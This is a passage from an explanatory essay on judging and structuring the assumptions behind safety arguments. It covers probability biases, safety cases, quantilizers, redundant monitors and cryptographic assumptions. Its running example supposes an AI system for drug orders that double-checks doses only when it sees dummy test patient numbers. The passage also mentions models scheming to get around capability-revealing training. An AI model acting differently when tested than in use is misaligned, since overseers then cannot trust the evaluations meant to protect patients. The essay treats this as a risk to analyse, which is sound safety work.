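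The factor of ten is a guess, as is Dorling's fiftieth. Dorling checked that his conclusion held under large changes in the starting probabilities, but if every rival to Newton's theory had predicted the observation, the probability of T would have fallen to 0.78 instead of 0.897. The company's conclusion is just as sensitive to its guess. If the error were only twice as likely under a failure of A2, instead of ten times, A2 would have a 57 per cent chance of being the false assumption and A1 would still have a 29 per cent chance.

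## Can the probabilities put on assumptions be trusted?

The company's original doubts, 2 per cent each for A1 and A2 and 1 per cent for A3, were guesses too. In experiments, people's guesses of this kind have changed when a question was worded or divided differently, even though its meaning stayed the same. Some of the resulting errors would make the company's doubts too low and others too high, so it can't correct for all of them by adding a margin.

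### Missing branches and split cases

Engineers use fault trees, diagrams that sort the causes of a failure into branches, to check that they have considered everything. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) tested whether people notice when branches are missing. The tree in the study sorted the reasons a car might not start into six named branches and a seventh for all other problems. Participants estimated what share of failures belonged to each branch.

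People who saw the whole tree put about 8 per cent under "all other problems" and a combined 39 per cent under the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. Another group saw a tree without those three branches, so they should have put about 47 per cent under "all other problems", but they put only 14 per cent there. Experienced mechanics made much the same mistake.

This error makes doubts too low. If the company shows its reviewers a list of the situations it tested, they will probably underestimate how many are missing, and so be too confident in A1. Within A2, the company might set aside 0.3 per cent for anything it had not thought of. This is its equivalent of the "all other problems" branch, and is probably too small.

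Tversky and Koehler (1994) proposed an explanation in *Support Theory*. They suggested that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Each description has some support, s, which is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of A rather than B is:

P(A, B) = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B))

Splitting a hypothesis into parts brings more evidence to mind, so people usually give the parts a higher total probability than they give the whole. In one experiment, Stanford students estimated the chance that a random American death had a given cause. They gave natural causes 58 per cent, but the separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73 per cent. The total for unnatural causes rose from 32 to 53 per cent when students judged accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes separately.

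More than nine in ten American deaths were natural, so splitting made the estimate for natural causes more accurate and the estimate for unnatural causes less accurate. When Breaker divides the doubt about A2 into patient numbers, dates, short sessions and orders that never fail, the total will probably rise, but the company can't assume that either the old total or the new one is accurate. Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that the effect can also reverse. People may judge a category less probable when they are given unusual examples of it than when they are given none. A Breaker who illustrates a common kind of failure with one bizarre case could therefore make the company too confident.

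### Detailed stories

A detailed story can't be more probable than a vaguer version, because whenever the detailed story comes true, the vaguer one does too. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman reported that professional forecasters break this rule. In 1982 they asked one group of forecasters for the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year, and another group for the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The average estimates were 0.14 per cent for the suspension and 0.47 per cent for both events.

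In the same way, a vivid account of the system learning to rely on dummy patient numbers could make the company doubt A2 too much. But a detailed account from Builder of how graders will catch each harm could make the company doubt A3 too little.

Asking for a number of cases instead of a percentage can reduce errors. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65 per cent of participants gave the second group the higher figure, though it is part of the first. When they asked for the number of men out of 100 in each group, only 25 per cent made this error. The company could ask its reviewers how many of 1,000 systems that passed similar tests would behave differently in use.

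### Needing an assumption to be true

Raymond Arnold, who has run workshops on making plans, informally observed a more direct error. He gave three junior alignment researchers levels of *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game that people normally solve by experimenting, and asked them to write a complete plan before making a move. Each concluded that the level was impossible unless some questionable assumption was true, and then gave that assumption a probability of about 70 per cent. When the plan failed, they found another seemingly necessary assumption and gave it about 70 per cent too. Each made three attempts, and all nine assumptions were false.

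If the nine estimates had been accurate and independent, the chance of this would have been about 1 in 50,000. One researcher lowered their estimate to 60 per cent on a later attempt, but that hardly changes the calculation. Nine predictions from three people are weak evidence, and puzzle designers try to mislead. A later group that included more experienced people did better. One of them solved the level on the first attempt, and another failed but had given a suitably low estimate.

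The researchers' spoken comments are more informative than the score. They admitted that they would not normally have thought the assumption likely, and raised its probability because the plan needed it. The company is in the same position with A2, because it cannot release the system without that assumption. It could ask someone to estimate the probability of A2 before telling them what depends on the answer.

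### The multiple-stage fallacy

Doubts about an argument can also be too high because it has many steps. Yudkowsky's *Multiple-Stage Fallacy* (2016) describes how someone can make almost any conclusion look improbable by dividing it into stages, hesitating to give any stage a high probability, and multiplying the results. His best-known example is Nate Silver's 2015 forecast of Donald Trump's chances of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to survive and gave him a 50 per cent chance at each, which comes to about 2 per cent, but Trump won the nomination.

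One mistake here is to forget that surviving the early stages is evidence about the later ones. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a candidate is strong and survives each stage with probability 0.95, and a 90 per cent chance that he is weak and survives each with probability 0.45. Before the race begins, his chance at any given stage is 50 per cent, because (0.1 × 0.95) + (0.9 × 0.45) = 0.5. But his chance of surviving all six is:

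(0.1 × 0.95⁶) + (0.9 × 0.45⁶) ≈ 0.081

The chance of passing all six stages is 8 per cent, about five times the result of multiplying together six chances of one half. A candidate who has passed five stages is probably strong, so his chance of passing the sixth is 86 per cent.

The usual reply is that multiplication is sound if each probability is conditional on the earlier stages. This deals with the dependence between stages, but people may still be reluctant to write down a number close to 1. Twenty stages at 99 per cent each give 82 per cent, while twenty at 95 per cent give 36, so rounding 99 down to 95 out of modesty more than halves the result. Yudkowsky also points out that a list of stages usually describes only one route to an outcome that could come about in other ways.

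In a safety argument, these errors make the system look more dangerous than it is, while in an argument that AI will cause a disaster, they make the disaster look less likely. The company adds up its doubts, which requires no conditional probabilities, but hesitant estimates inflate that total too. To dismiss a large total, though, the company would have to show which of its doubts are too high, not just name the fallacy.

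### Counting and resolving doubts

Some safety engineers prefer to track doubts instead of assigning probabilities. *Eliminative Argumentation* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2015) treats confidence as growing when engineers identify reasons for doubt, called defeaters, and eliminate them. For example, the claim that a light will come on when someone flips the switch could be false because the bulb is defective, there is no power, or the switch isn't connected. If engineers have ruled out two of these three defeaters, they write the result as 2|3. They treat this as a record of how many defeaters they have eliminated, not as a probability of two-thirds.

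If a reviewer then thinks of a fourth defeater, the record becomes 2|4, although nothing about the light has changed. The record is useful as long as nobody mistakes it for a score. A team could make its record look better by adding dozens of trivial defeaters and eliminating them all, even if the one left was serious, such as that the bulb might explode.

Assurance 2.0, the method that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed for safety cases, is stricter. Engineers must show that each defeater is mistaken, change the system or the argument to deal with it, or accept the remaining doubt as a negligible risk. As Barrett and colleagues explain, a claim with an unresolved defeater counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it, up to the conclusion that the system is safe.

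The standard behind this rule comes from the theory of knowledge. *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2020) requires a justification so thorough that the engineers can't imagine any new information that would change their minds. Rushby answers the objection that nobody can think of everything by making completeness a claim with its own evidence. If an argument deals with hazards one by one, it should also claim that the list of hazards is complete, and support this with evidence about the method the engineers used to find them, how carefully they applied it and how well it has worked before.

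A1 is a claim of this kind, and stating it gives reviewers something specific to challenge. But people still have to judge whether the evidence for it is good enough, and the fault-tree experiments suggest they will be too easily satisfied.

### The probability that software has no faults

Rushby does use probability for one purpose. Regulators want catastrophic failures to be so rare that none is likely in the whole life of an aircraft type, which may be 100 million flights or more. Nobody can establish such a low rate by testing alone. Rushby, following Strigini and Povyakalo, starts with the probability p that the software contains no faults at all. If f is the chance that faulty software fails on any one flight, the probability of n flights without a failure is:

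p + (1 − p) × (1 − f)ⁿ

Suppose p is 0.9 and f is one in 10 million. Over 100 million flights, faulty software would almost certainly fail, so the second term is close to zero. The total is still 90 per cent, because software without faults never fails. Engineers can therefore make a claim about 100 million flights by defending a figure of 0.9, which is much closer to the range of probabilities that people have experience of getting right and wrong.

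A 90 per cent chance isn't enough on its own, since we would expect one in ten aircraft types approved this way to have faulty software. The rest of the confidence comes from operating experience. Strigini and Povyakalo showed that if p is above 0.9 and the type has made more than a tenth of its lifetime flights without a failure, the chance of completing the rest without one is well above 90 per cent, even on the most pessimistic assumptions about f.

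Rushby suggests defending the 0.9 with the record of similar software. He notes that no civil aircraft has had a catastrophic failure attributed to software that met the strictest level of the aviation standard. This remains true after the two Boeing 737 Max crashes, he says, because as far as anyone knows the software did what its requirements specified, and the requirements were wrong. So p can be high while the aircraft is dangerous, if the calculation leaves out the assumption that failed.

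Rushby thinks the same analysis could apply to other systems, even autonomous ones, but acknowledges that machine learning makes it harder to foresee what a system might do. An AI company also has no long record of similar systems from which to estimate p, and it can't safely build one through use if the first failure could be catastrophic.

### An audit that presumed safety

In September 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot pipe. Charles Haddon-Cave investigated for the government, and his 2009 report, *The Nimrod Review*, concluded that the aircraft's safety case had been the best chance to find the design flaws. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence drew up the safety case between 2001 and 2005, with QinetiQ as independent adviser.

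Haddon-Cave found that the people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for thirty years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. When BAE Systems presented its work as finished in 2004, more than 40 per cent of the hazards were still open and about 30 per cent were unclassified. The company did not give its customer these figures.

Thirty years of flying was evidence, but a few dozen aircraft fly far fewer hours than a large airliner fleet, so their history could rule out frequent fires much better than rare ones. The reviewers treated this history as settling the question, so nothing they found or failed to finish could count against it.

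A record in the style of eliminative argumentation would have made the unfinished hazard analyses hard to miss, and under the rules of Assurance 2.0, the safety claim would have counted as unsupported. But neither method works if the people applying it mark doubts as resolved because they already believe the system is safe. Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" to direct attention to what could go wrong.

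### Counterexamples to the formulas

Researchers have proposed many formulas for turning judgements about the parts of a safety case into a figure for the whole. Graydon and Holloway tested twelve of these techniques, much as Breaker tests a plan, in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a 2016 NASA report also published as a journal article in 2017. They reproduced the inventors' examples where they could, then altered them slightly to see whether the results were still believable.

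Graydon and Holloway found counterexamples to nine of the twelve. Of the other three papers, two gave no example that they could reproduce, and one gave an example that they could not adapt. Rushby later wrote, wrongly, that all twelve had failed. In one counterexample, the argument that a system is safe depends on its list of hazards being complete. When they cut confidence in the list from 99.9 per cent to 0.01 per cent, confidence in safety fell only from 89.996 per cent to 86.404 per cent.

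Other counterexamples exploit averaging. If one claim has 95 per cent confidence and another has 50, the average is 72.5 per cent. Replacing the stronger claim with ten narrower ones at 95 per cent each raises the average to 90.9 per cent, although nobody has learned anything new about the system.

Graydon and Holloway also looked for evidence that the techniques worked. Most inventors offered only an example with a plausible answer. One team ran an experiment with 31 students, but apparently used the same data to set up its technique and to test it. Another surveyed 21 safety experts, of whom 13 agreed that its technique would make assessments more accurate. Graydon and Holloway concluded that nobody should use figures from these techniques to decide whether to put a critical system into service until controlled experiments or historical studies had tested them.

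In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) replied that most of these failures come from calculating too early. In Assurance 2.0, engineers assign probabilities only after they have resolved the defeaters and checked that the argument is sound. Nobody would accept a hazard list if they had only 0.01 per cent confidence that it was complete, so the calculation would never begin. If it did, Bloomfield and Rushby's formula would put confidence in safety at 0.009 per cent. They call the splitting example contrived, because ten small sets of tests would each deserve less confidence than one large set.

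They previously recommended multiplying probabilities or adding doubts, but now advise against both for general use, because the results are very low for almost any large argument and hardly reflect why the argument has several parts. Some parts may cover separate dangers, while others provide different kinds of evidence about the same danger. They still think multiplication is right for some arguments, and that both calculations can show where to investigate further.

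The company has no reason to stop adding its doubts together, because its argument needs all three assumptions. A low guarantee may be disappointing without being a mistake. The reply to Graydon and Holloway protects the new method from their most absurd cases, but it relies on people to reject weak claims beforehand. It doesn't provide the experiments Graydon and Holloway asked for.

### Estimates and objections from language models

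For frontier AI, Barrett and colleagues tried to make the estimates at least reproducible. They adapted the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of one another's answers and revise their own. Their 50 experts were copies of one small language model, GPT-4o-mini, playing roles such as economist and policy analyst. The process ran for up to five rounds and ended early if the answers were close enough.

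The researchers first tried the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that had already been resolved, but only after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, meaning that its probabilities more closely matched how often things happened. Its estimates were also less extreme, which can help calibration without making a forecaster informative. For example, if half of all events happen, someone who always answers 50 per cent is perfectly calibrated.

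The panel then estimated how likely eight defeaters to a cyberattack safety case were to prove true. It gave seven of them, including the possibility that serious attacks stay undisclosed, probabilities between 62 and 73 per cent. It gave 19 per cent to the eighth, that models might scheme to get around the training meant to reveal their abilities. Ten repeated runs gave similar results, but repeating a question to copies of the same model shows only that the model is consistent, and the copies may all overlook the same thing.

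Barrett and colleagues use numbers more modestly, to help decide which defeaters to investigate first. They start with any that threaten the logic of the argument, then those that could force the largest changes. They rank the rest by how likely each is to prove correct, how much work it would take to resolve, and how much confidence would rise if it were refuted. With their illustrative figures, refuting a doubt about whether monitoring detects new attacks would raise confidence in part of the case from 17 to 25 per cent, while refuting one about whether the developer would shut the system down would raise it only to 20 per cent. Both totals are far too low to justify releasing anything, but the ranking could stay the same even if they were badly wrong. The researchers also recommend bringing in outside critics, because developers assessing their own system are likely to reason towards the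 answer they want.

Language models can also propose the defeaters. In early trials on two systems, *CoDefeater* (Gohar and Lutz, 2024) found that the models proposed both defeaters that analysts already knew about and feasible ones they had not foreseen. Someone then has to judge which are worth pursuing, and people disagree. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) analysed two reviewers' ratings of 171 machine-written defeaters for a car's cruise control and for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider from its own beam. The reviewers scored how well each defeater explained what was wrong, where in the argument the problem lay, and why it mattered.

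The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. The values ranged from −0.024 to 0.442. On why the cruise-control defeaters mattered, the reviewers agreed in 42 cases out of 75, or 56 per cent, when chance alone would have produced 57. (Chance agreement was high because both reviewers gave most defeaters the top mark.)

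Rohlinger and colleagues then trained software to rate defeaters, using those on which the two reviewers had agreed. It scored an average of 0.84 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. Using software makes the ratings more consistent, but it learned from the reviewers' shared opinions about whether a defeater was specific and reasonable. If both had given a low mark to a vague warning about a real fault, the software would have learned to do the same.

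## Is it better to rely on a few strong assumptions or many weak ones?

If a safety argument rests on two assumptions, each with a 5 per cent chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is at most 10 per cent. The same limit applies to ten assumptions with a 1 per cent chance each, so we can't tell which argument is safer by counting assumptions. Joining the ten into one with "and" wouldn't remove any of the doubt.

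A strong assumption claims more than a weak one, so it can be false in more ways. If one assumption implies another, the second is at least as probable as the first. For example, "graders recognise every serious harm" implies "graders recognise every dangerous dose", so the claim about doses is at least as probable. When neither assumption implies the other, their strength is a poor guide to the evidence for them, because even a very weak claim, such as one about a single hospital, can be a guess.

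### The case for a short list

Reviewers can examine each assumption more thoroughly when there are fewer of them. If the company has 100 hours of reviewers' time, it can give 50 hours to each of two assumptions or ten hours to each of ten. A reviewer with ten hours might read the test scenarios for drug orders, while one with 50 might also spend a week in a hospital pharmacy and find out which orders the scenarios leave out. A short list also has fewer places where one claim has to connect with the next. The company has already found a gap at one of these connections and added A2 to fill it.

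Small errors in the estimates also matter less when the list is short. If every doubt is one percentage point too low, the total should rise from 10 per cent to 12 for two assumptions, but to 20 for ten. A doubt of 1 per cent is also harder to justify than one of 5. The company's record of one failure among twenty reviewed assumptions might support a doubt of 5 per cent about a new one, but not 1 per cent.

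These advantages disappear if the list is short because it is vague. "The system is trustworthy" is a single assumption, but a reviewer with 50 hours to test it wouldn't know where to start.

### The case for a long list

The company can test weak assumptions separately. It might divide A3, the claim that graders recognise every serious harm in the tests, into ten claims, each about a different kind of harm, and plant 30 examples of each kind in the transcripts. Suppose the graders miss half of the security holes and catch everything else. The company then knows which graders to retrain. If it had looked only at the total, 285 of 300 planted harms caught, or 95 per cent, it might have been satisfied.

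Separate tests also help with Duhem's problem, since the company can look for the false assumption directly instead of inferring which one it is.

The ten claims may share a cause of failure, though. Perhaps the graders are careful during the trial, when they know that someone has planted harms, and careless for the rest of the year. The ten good results would then be much weaker evidence than they seem, and all ten doubts would be too low at once. (If the doubts are accurate, a shared cause does no harm to an argument that needs all ten claims, because failures that coincide only lower the total.)

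Dividing an assumption therefore makes sense when the company can investigate the parts separately. Otherwise it makes the list longer without making the argument easier to check.

### Weakening an assumption to what the argument needs

Both options so far divide the same total content into assumptions differently. It is usually better to assume less, if the conclusion still follows.

The company can find out how much it has to claim by checking what each step of its argument uses. A3 requires the graders to catch every serious harm, but the system passes only if they find none. So if the system did the same kind of harm in three tests, it would fail even if the graders noticed only one. The company can therefore replace A3 with the weaker assumption that if the system does serious harm in some kind of test situation, the graders recognise it at least once.

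Suppose graders miss one harm in ten, each independently of the others. Given three harms, they have about a 73 per cent chance (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) of recognising all of them, but a 99.9 per cent chance of recognising at least one. Assuming only that they recognise at least one leaves the conclusion just as useful. The gain in probability would be much smaller if the misses had a shared cause, because a harm that is too subtle for one grader may be too subtle for all of them, however often it appears.

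### The quantilizer

Demski's example of a proposal that assumes as little as possible is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor of MIRI introduced in a 2015 paper. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that Taylor was responding to a problem with AI systems that choose the action with the highest expected score. If people ask such a system to make money on the stock market, it has no reason to avoid causing a crash unless the score takes crashes into account. To call the system safe, its designers have to make the very strong assumption that they left nothing important out of the score.

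A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as one that weights each action by how likely a human trader is to take it. It sorts the actions by expected score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random in proportion to their original weights.

Suppose a human trader is equally likely to take any of a million actions, exactly one of which would crash the market. The trader has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of choosing it. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer chooses at random from the 10,000 actions with the highest scores. In the worst case, the disastrous action is one of them, and the quantilizer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing it. If that action had the highest score, an ordinary optimiser would be certain to choose it.

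The general proof is short. The actions that the quantilizer keeps had a total probability of q, and now have a total probability of 1, so each has become 1/q times as likely. The rest now have a probability of zero. If γ(a) is the trusted probability of an action a, and h(a) is the harm it does, then:

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ Σ (γ(a) ÷ q) × h(a) = (1/q) × expected harm of the trusted distribution

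The proof works for any measure of harm that is never negative, so the designers need to know only that the trusted actions rarely lead to a catastrophe, not what one would look like. *New paper* also reports Taylor's result that no other method does better within the same limit on harm. *When to use quantilization* puts the condition in terms of probabilities and states that quantilizing gives the highest expected score if no action may become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the trusted source. Setting q to 1 means imitating the trusted source.

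A smaller q lets the system outperform human traders by more, but weakens the guarantee. In the example, q must be at least 0.02 to keep the limit on the probability of a crash within 0.005 per cent. At q = 0.000001 that limit is 1, so there is no guarantee. Demski accepts that a quantilizer fails if it optimises too hard, but he likes that the theory defines how much optimisation is too much.

The designers still have to make several assumptions, most importantly that the trusted distribution is as safe as they think. If human traders would crash the market once in 10,000 actions instead of once in a million, the guarantee for q = 0.01 only limits the chance of a crash to 1 in 100. The designers also have to assume that the system draws from that distribution, and a learned imitation of human traders might give a strange action far more weight than any trader would.

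The designers must count harms without subtracting benefits. Suppose half the trusted actions do $1 of good that the score leaves out, and half do $1 of harm. The average effect is zero, so the guarantee would limit harm to 1/q times zero, which is zero. But a quantilizer with q = 0.5 might keep only the harmful half, and would then do $1 of harm every time. If the designers count only the harms, the trusted actions do an average of 50 cents of harm, and the guarantee correctly limits harm to $1.

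The guarantee also covers only a single choice. Over 10,000 choices, each with a 0.0001 chance of disaster, the chances add up to 1. The problem is worse for a crash that takes three particular trades in a row, because the quantilizer can make each trade 100 times as likely and the whole sequence a million times as likely. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected scores. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to decision problems with many steps and shows that a computer can find the right policy efficiently. It generalises a version for repeated games that assumes the costs are independent.

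An older objection to systems that settle for "good enough" is that they might build an optimiser to do the work, since its results would certainly be good enough. A quantilizer limits this risk. If human traders would almost never build an optimiser, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would build one at most 100 times as often as they would.

### Safety margins

Weakening an assumption makes it less likely to fail. The company could also arrange its argument so that the conclusion is still supported if an assumption fails. In a footnote to *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Demski proposes measuring this with a safety margin, the number of assumptions that can fail while leaving at least one complete safety argument intact. In his example, three arguments each use a different pair of three assumptions. Any one assumption can fail and leave an argument intact, so the margin is 1. The company's present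 argument needs A1, A2 and A3, so its margin is zero. Demski would love to have even a margin of zero for an AI safety measure, provided that the one argument was convincing.

Suppose three monitors check every drug order that the company's system places, and the pharmacy's software blocks an order if at least two of them flag it. The company makes three assumptions, one for each monitor, that the monitor flags every dangerous order. Any two of these assumptions are enough to show that no dangerous order gets through, so this plan has the structure of Demski's example.

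If the doubt about each monitor is 5 per cent, all three arguments fail only when at least two monitors do. If the failures are independent, the probability is:

- exactly two fail: 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 = 0.007125
- all three fail: 0.05³ = 0.000125

The total is 0.00725, or about 0.7 per cent.

Without independence, the company can use Ernest Adams's refinement of the sum of the doubts. A set of premises is essential if the conclusion no longer follows when all of them are removed, but still follows if any one of them is kept. Adams gives each premise a weight of 1 divided by the size of the smallest essential set it belongs to, or zero if it belongs to none. The doubt about the conclusion is at most the weighted sum of the doubts about the premises.

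If the company loses any two monitors, it has no argument left, but it can spare any one. Each essential set therefore has two members, and each assumption has a weight of ½. The doubt about the conclusion is at most:

(½ × 5%) + (½ × 5%) + (½ × 5%) = 7.5%

The weights work because the plain sum of 15 per cent counts every disaster at least twice, once for each monitor that has failed, so the probability of a disaster is at most half that sum, or 7.5 per cent. It reaches this limit if each of the three pairs fails together 2.5 per cent of the time and the monitors never fail in any other way. Each monitor then fails 5 per cent of the time, and at least two fail 7.5 per cent of the time. If all three always failed together, a disaster would occur only 5 per cent of the time.

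The same method gives the figures for other ways of using three assumptions with 5 per cent doubt each:

| What the conclusion needs | Safety margin | Chance that no argument stands, if failures are independent | Highest possible chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three assumptions | 0 | 14.3% | 15% |
| Any two of them | 1 | 0.7% | 7.5% |
| Any one of them | 2 | 0.01% | 5% |

Independence hardly matters when the conclusion needs all three assumptions, but most of the benefit of redundancy depends on it. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that something disables all three monitors at once, such as a new drug that none of them recognises, and that they otherwise fail independently. If each monitor's total chance of failing is still 5 per cent, the chance that at least two fail is about 1.5 per cent, twice as high as without the shared cause.

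The company could reduce this danger by replacing two of the monitors with a table of maximum doses and a human pharmacist. The three checks are unlikely to be wrong about the same drug for the same reason, but they might still all fail if they rely on a patient record that gives the wrong weight.

The company also has to count assumptions that every argument uses. If the blocking software doesn't work, it doesn't matter how many monitors object. The assumption that it works has a weight of 1 and brings the margin of the whole plan back to zero. A 1 per cent doubt about the software raises the limit from 7.5 to 8.5 per cent. Even if all failures are independent, the total rises from 0.7 to 1.7 per cent.

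Demski warns that people can inflate a safety margin by lowering their standards. He imagines a paper that reports an impressive margin of 6, although none of its arguments is conclusive. Suppose the company collects six assumptions, any one of which would be enough, but gives each a 40 per cent chance of failing. The margin is 5. If the failures are independent, the chance that all six fail is 0.4 per cent, but if they share a cause, that chance could be as high as 40 per cent. A single assumption with a 5 per cent chance of failing has a margin of zero and could easily be the better choice. Readers can interpret the margin only if they also know how doubtful each assumption is and why the assumptions are unlikely to fail together.

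### Arguments with several legs

Safety engineers call separate arguments for the same claim "legs". A British defence standard for software suggested using two, one based on mathematical proof and one on statistical testing. Engineers had long used diverse designs to limit the effect of human error. In *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, Bloomfield and Littlewood considered whether diverse arguments could raise confidence in a similar way.

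Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, calculated how much a second leg adds to confidence in a simplified case. The claim is that a piece of safety software fails on fewer than one in 1,000 of the times it is needed. The testing leg is a long series of tests without a failure, and it depends on the oracle, which is whatever determines whether each test output is correct. The verification leg is a proof that the software meets its specification, and it depends on the specification being right. Someone who misunderstands what the software should do may get both the specification and the oracle wrong, so the two legs can fail for the same reason.

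In one of their examples, either leg alone leaves a doubt of 12 per cent, and the two together leave 4.5 per cent. This is a large improvement, but multiplying the two doubts would have given 1.4 per cent. The example is also favourable, because its starting probabilities put the chance that the specification and the oracle are both wrong at 10 per cent, whereas independence would make it 17.5 per cent.

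In another example, the starting chance that the specification and the oracle are both wrong is 10 per cent; it would be 4 per cent if they were independent. The verification leg alone leaves a doubt of 12 per cent, the testing leg alone leaves 7.4 per cent, and the two together leave 6.2 per cent. Adding the verification leg to the testing leg therefore removes only about a sixth of the doubt. The two examples differ in other ways too, but when Littlewood and Wright varied only the link between specification and oracle, a stronger link reduced the benefit of the second leg.

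A second leg can even lower confidence. In one of their examples, an expert starts out 80 per cent confident in the claim. A successful proof alone would raise this to 96.6 per cent, and about 10,000 successful tests alone would raise it to 99.96 per cent. Together, the tests and the proof would raise it only to 96.7 per cent, so an expert who had already seen the tests would become less confident on learning that the proof had also succeeded.

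This happens because the expert thinks that software almost never meets a correct specification perfectly. In the example, a proof would succeed less than 1 per cent of the time if the specification were correct. The model also includes the cautious assumption that a proof always succeeds if the specification is wrong. A successful proof is therefore a reason to suspect the specification, and the expert's doubt about it rises from 0.04 per cent after the tests to 3.7 per cent after the proof. If the specification is wrong, the oracle is more likely to have been wrong too, in which case the tests are very weak evidence.

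Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that some of the figures in this example look unrealistic and take no position on whether real experts would ever hold such beliefs. They looked for an example in which adding tests to a successful proof lowers confidence but found none.

Still, the example shows a limit to comparing arguments with machinery. A system that needs only one of its two components to work is always at least as reliable as the better component. The calculation with the three monitors treats assumptions in the same way, because it fixes the doubt about each one at 5 per cent. In practice, evidence for one leg can change the doubt about the other. If two of the company's monitors have flagged nothing in a year of real orders, the company might conclude that the system is safe, or that neither monitor is working.

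### How cryptographers rank assumptions

Almost every cryptographic system depends on the assumption that some calculation is too hard for an attacker. Nobody yet knows how to prove such assumptions, so cryptographers have thought carefully about which ones to accept. In *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges* (2003), Naor proposed classifying assumptions by how easily someone could disprove them if they are false.

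He begins with a story in which Alice has designed a new scheme for signing digital messages, and Bob asks what assumption its security depends on. She answers that nobody can forge a new signature, even after seeing many genuine ones. Bob wonders whether this is any weaker than assuming the scheme is secure. If it isn't, her security proof is circular.

Naor's remedy is to ask whether someone could publish a challenge that an attacker could solve if the assumption were false. For the assumption that factoring is hard, a challenge might be a large number that is the product of two secret primes. Anyone who finds the primes can prove it by multiplying them. (If only a few such numbers are easy to factor, a random one will probably be hard, so Naor's actual challenge lets the solver choose from a large set.) He sorts assumptions into three classes and a remainder:

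| Class | What it takes to show that the assumption is false | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiently falsifiable | Solving a short challenge whose answer is quick to check | Factoring is hard |
| Falsifiable | Solving a challenge that may be much longer and slower to check | Breaking RSA, a widely used encryption method, is hard |
| Somewhat falsifiable | Supplying an attacking program for the checker to run | A standard fast cipher such as AES is secure |
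| None of these | Nobody knows a reliable way | Any program that produces a certain pair of numbers must "know" the secret exponent that links them |

Anyone who can factor large numbers can break RSA, so if RSA is hard to break, factoring must be hard too. The assumption that factoring is hard is therefore the weaker of the two, and it is also in the class that is easier to refute. But Naor warns that an efficiently falsifiable assumption can imply one that is not efficiently falsifiable, so a designer who weakens an assumption may make it more likely to be true but harder to test.

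The company might face this choice with A3. A single missed harm would refute the claim that graders recognise every serious harm. To refute the weaker claim that they notice each kind of harm at least once, Breaker has to find a kind that they miss every time. The weaker claim is still the better one to rely on, but because it is harder to refute, a few trials that fail to refute it are less reassuring.

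A1 does well by Naor's standard, because Breaker can refute it by naming a dangerous situation that is missing from the tests, and anyone can check the list. A2 is more like the assumption about AES, because the checker has to run the system to see whether it behaves differently when the patient number is real. An assumption that the system has no hidden harmful goal could be even worse, because even if it were false, a critic might have no evidence that others could check.

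Naor's classes leave out much that matters, including how long people have tried and failed to refute an assumption, which he calls a major reason for adopting one. Cryptographers have since proposed another standard, that an assumption should be independent of the system that relies on it. They were worried by a sharp increase in complicated new assumptions that were hard to separate from the systems built on them. Bob had the same complaint about Alice's scheme.

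People may not treat assumptions as independent, even when they are stated separately. Wikström (2019), in *Anomalous Look at Provable Security*, observes that breaking one cryptographic assumption or system can reduce trust in any other. He thinks this strengthens the case for studying combiners, which join several schemes so that the result is secure if at least one of them is. A simple combiner encrypts a message with one cipher, then encrypts the result with a second cipher and a separate key. An attacker who has broken only one cipher still can't read the message.

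## After a counterexample, should researchers repair, test or abandon the proposal?

Suppose the company's engineers confirm that the system double-checks doses only when it sees a dummy patient number. Then A2, the assumption that the system behaves in use as it does in tests, is false, and the safety argument fails. The company could abandon the release, or it could change the system, the argument, or only the argument's wording. Mathematicians face similar choices when they find a counterexample, but they can often tell more easily which repairs work.

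### A formula and its exceptions

Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, imagines a class discussing polyhedra, solids with flat faces. The pupils have noticed that if V is the number of corners, E the number of edges and F the number of faces, then V − E + F = 2. A cube, for example, gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The teacher offers a proof that goes back to the mathematician Cauchy:

1. Imagine that the polyhedron is hollow and made of thin rubber. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat. Since one face has gone, the flat network should give V − E + F = 1.
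2. Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays the same.
3. Remove the triangles one at a time. Each removal takes away either one face and one edge, or one face, two edges and a corner, so the total again stays the same. The last triangle gives 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

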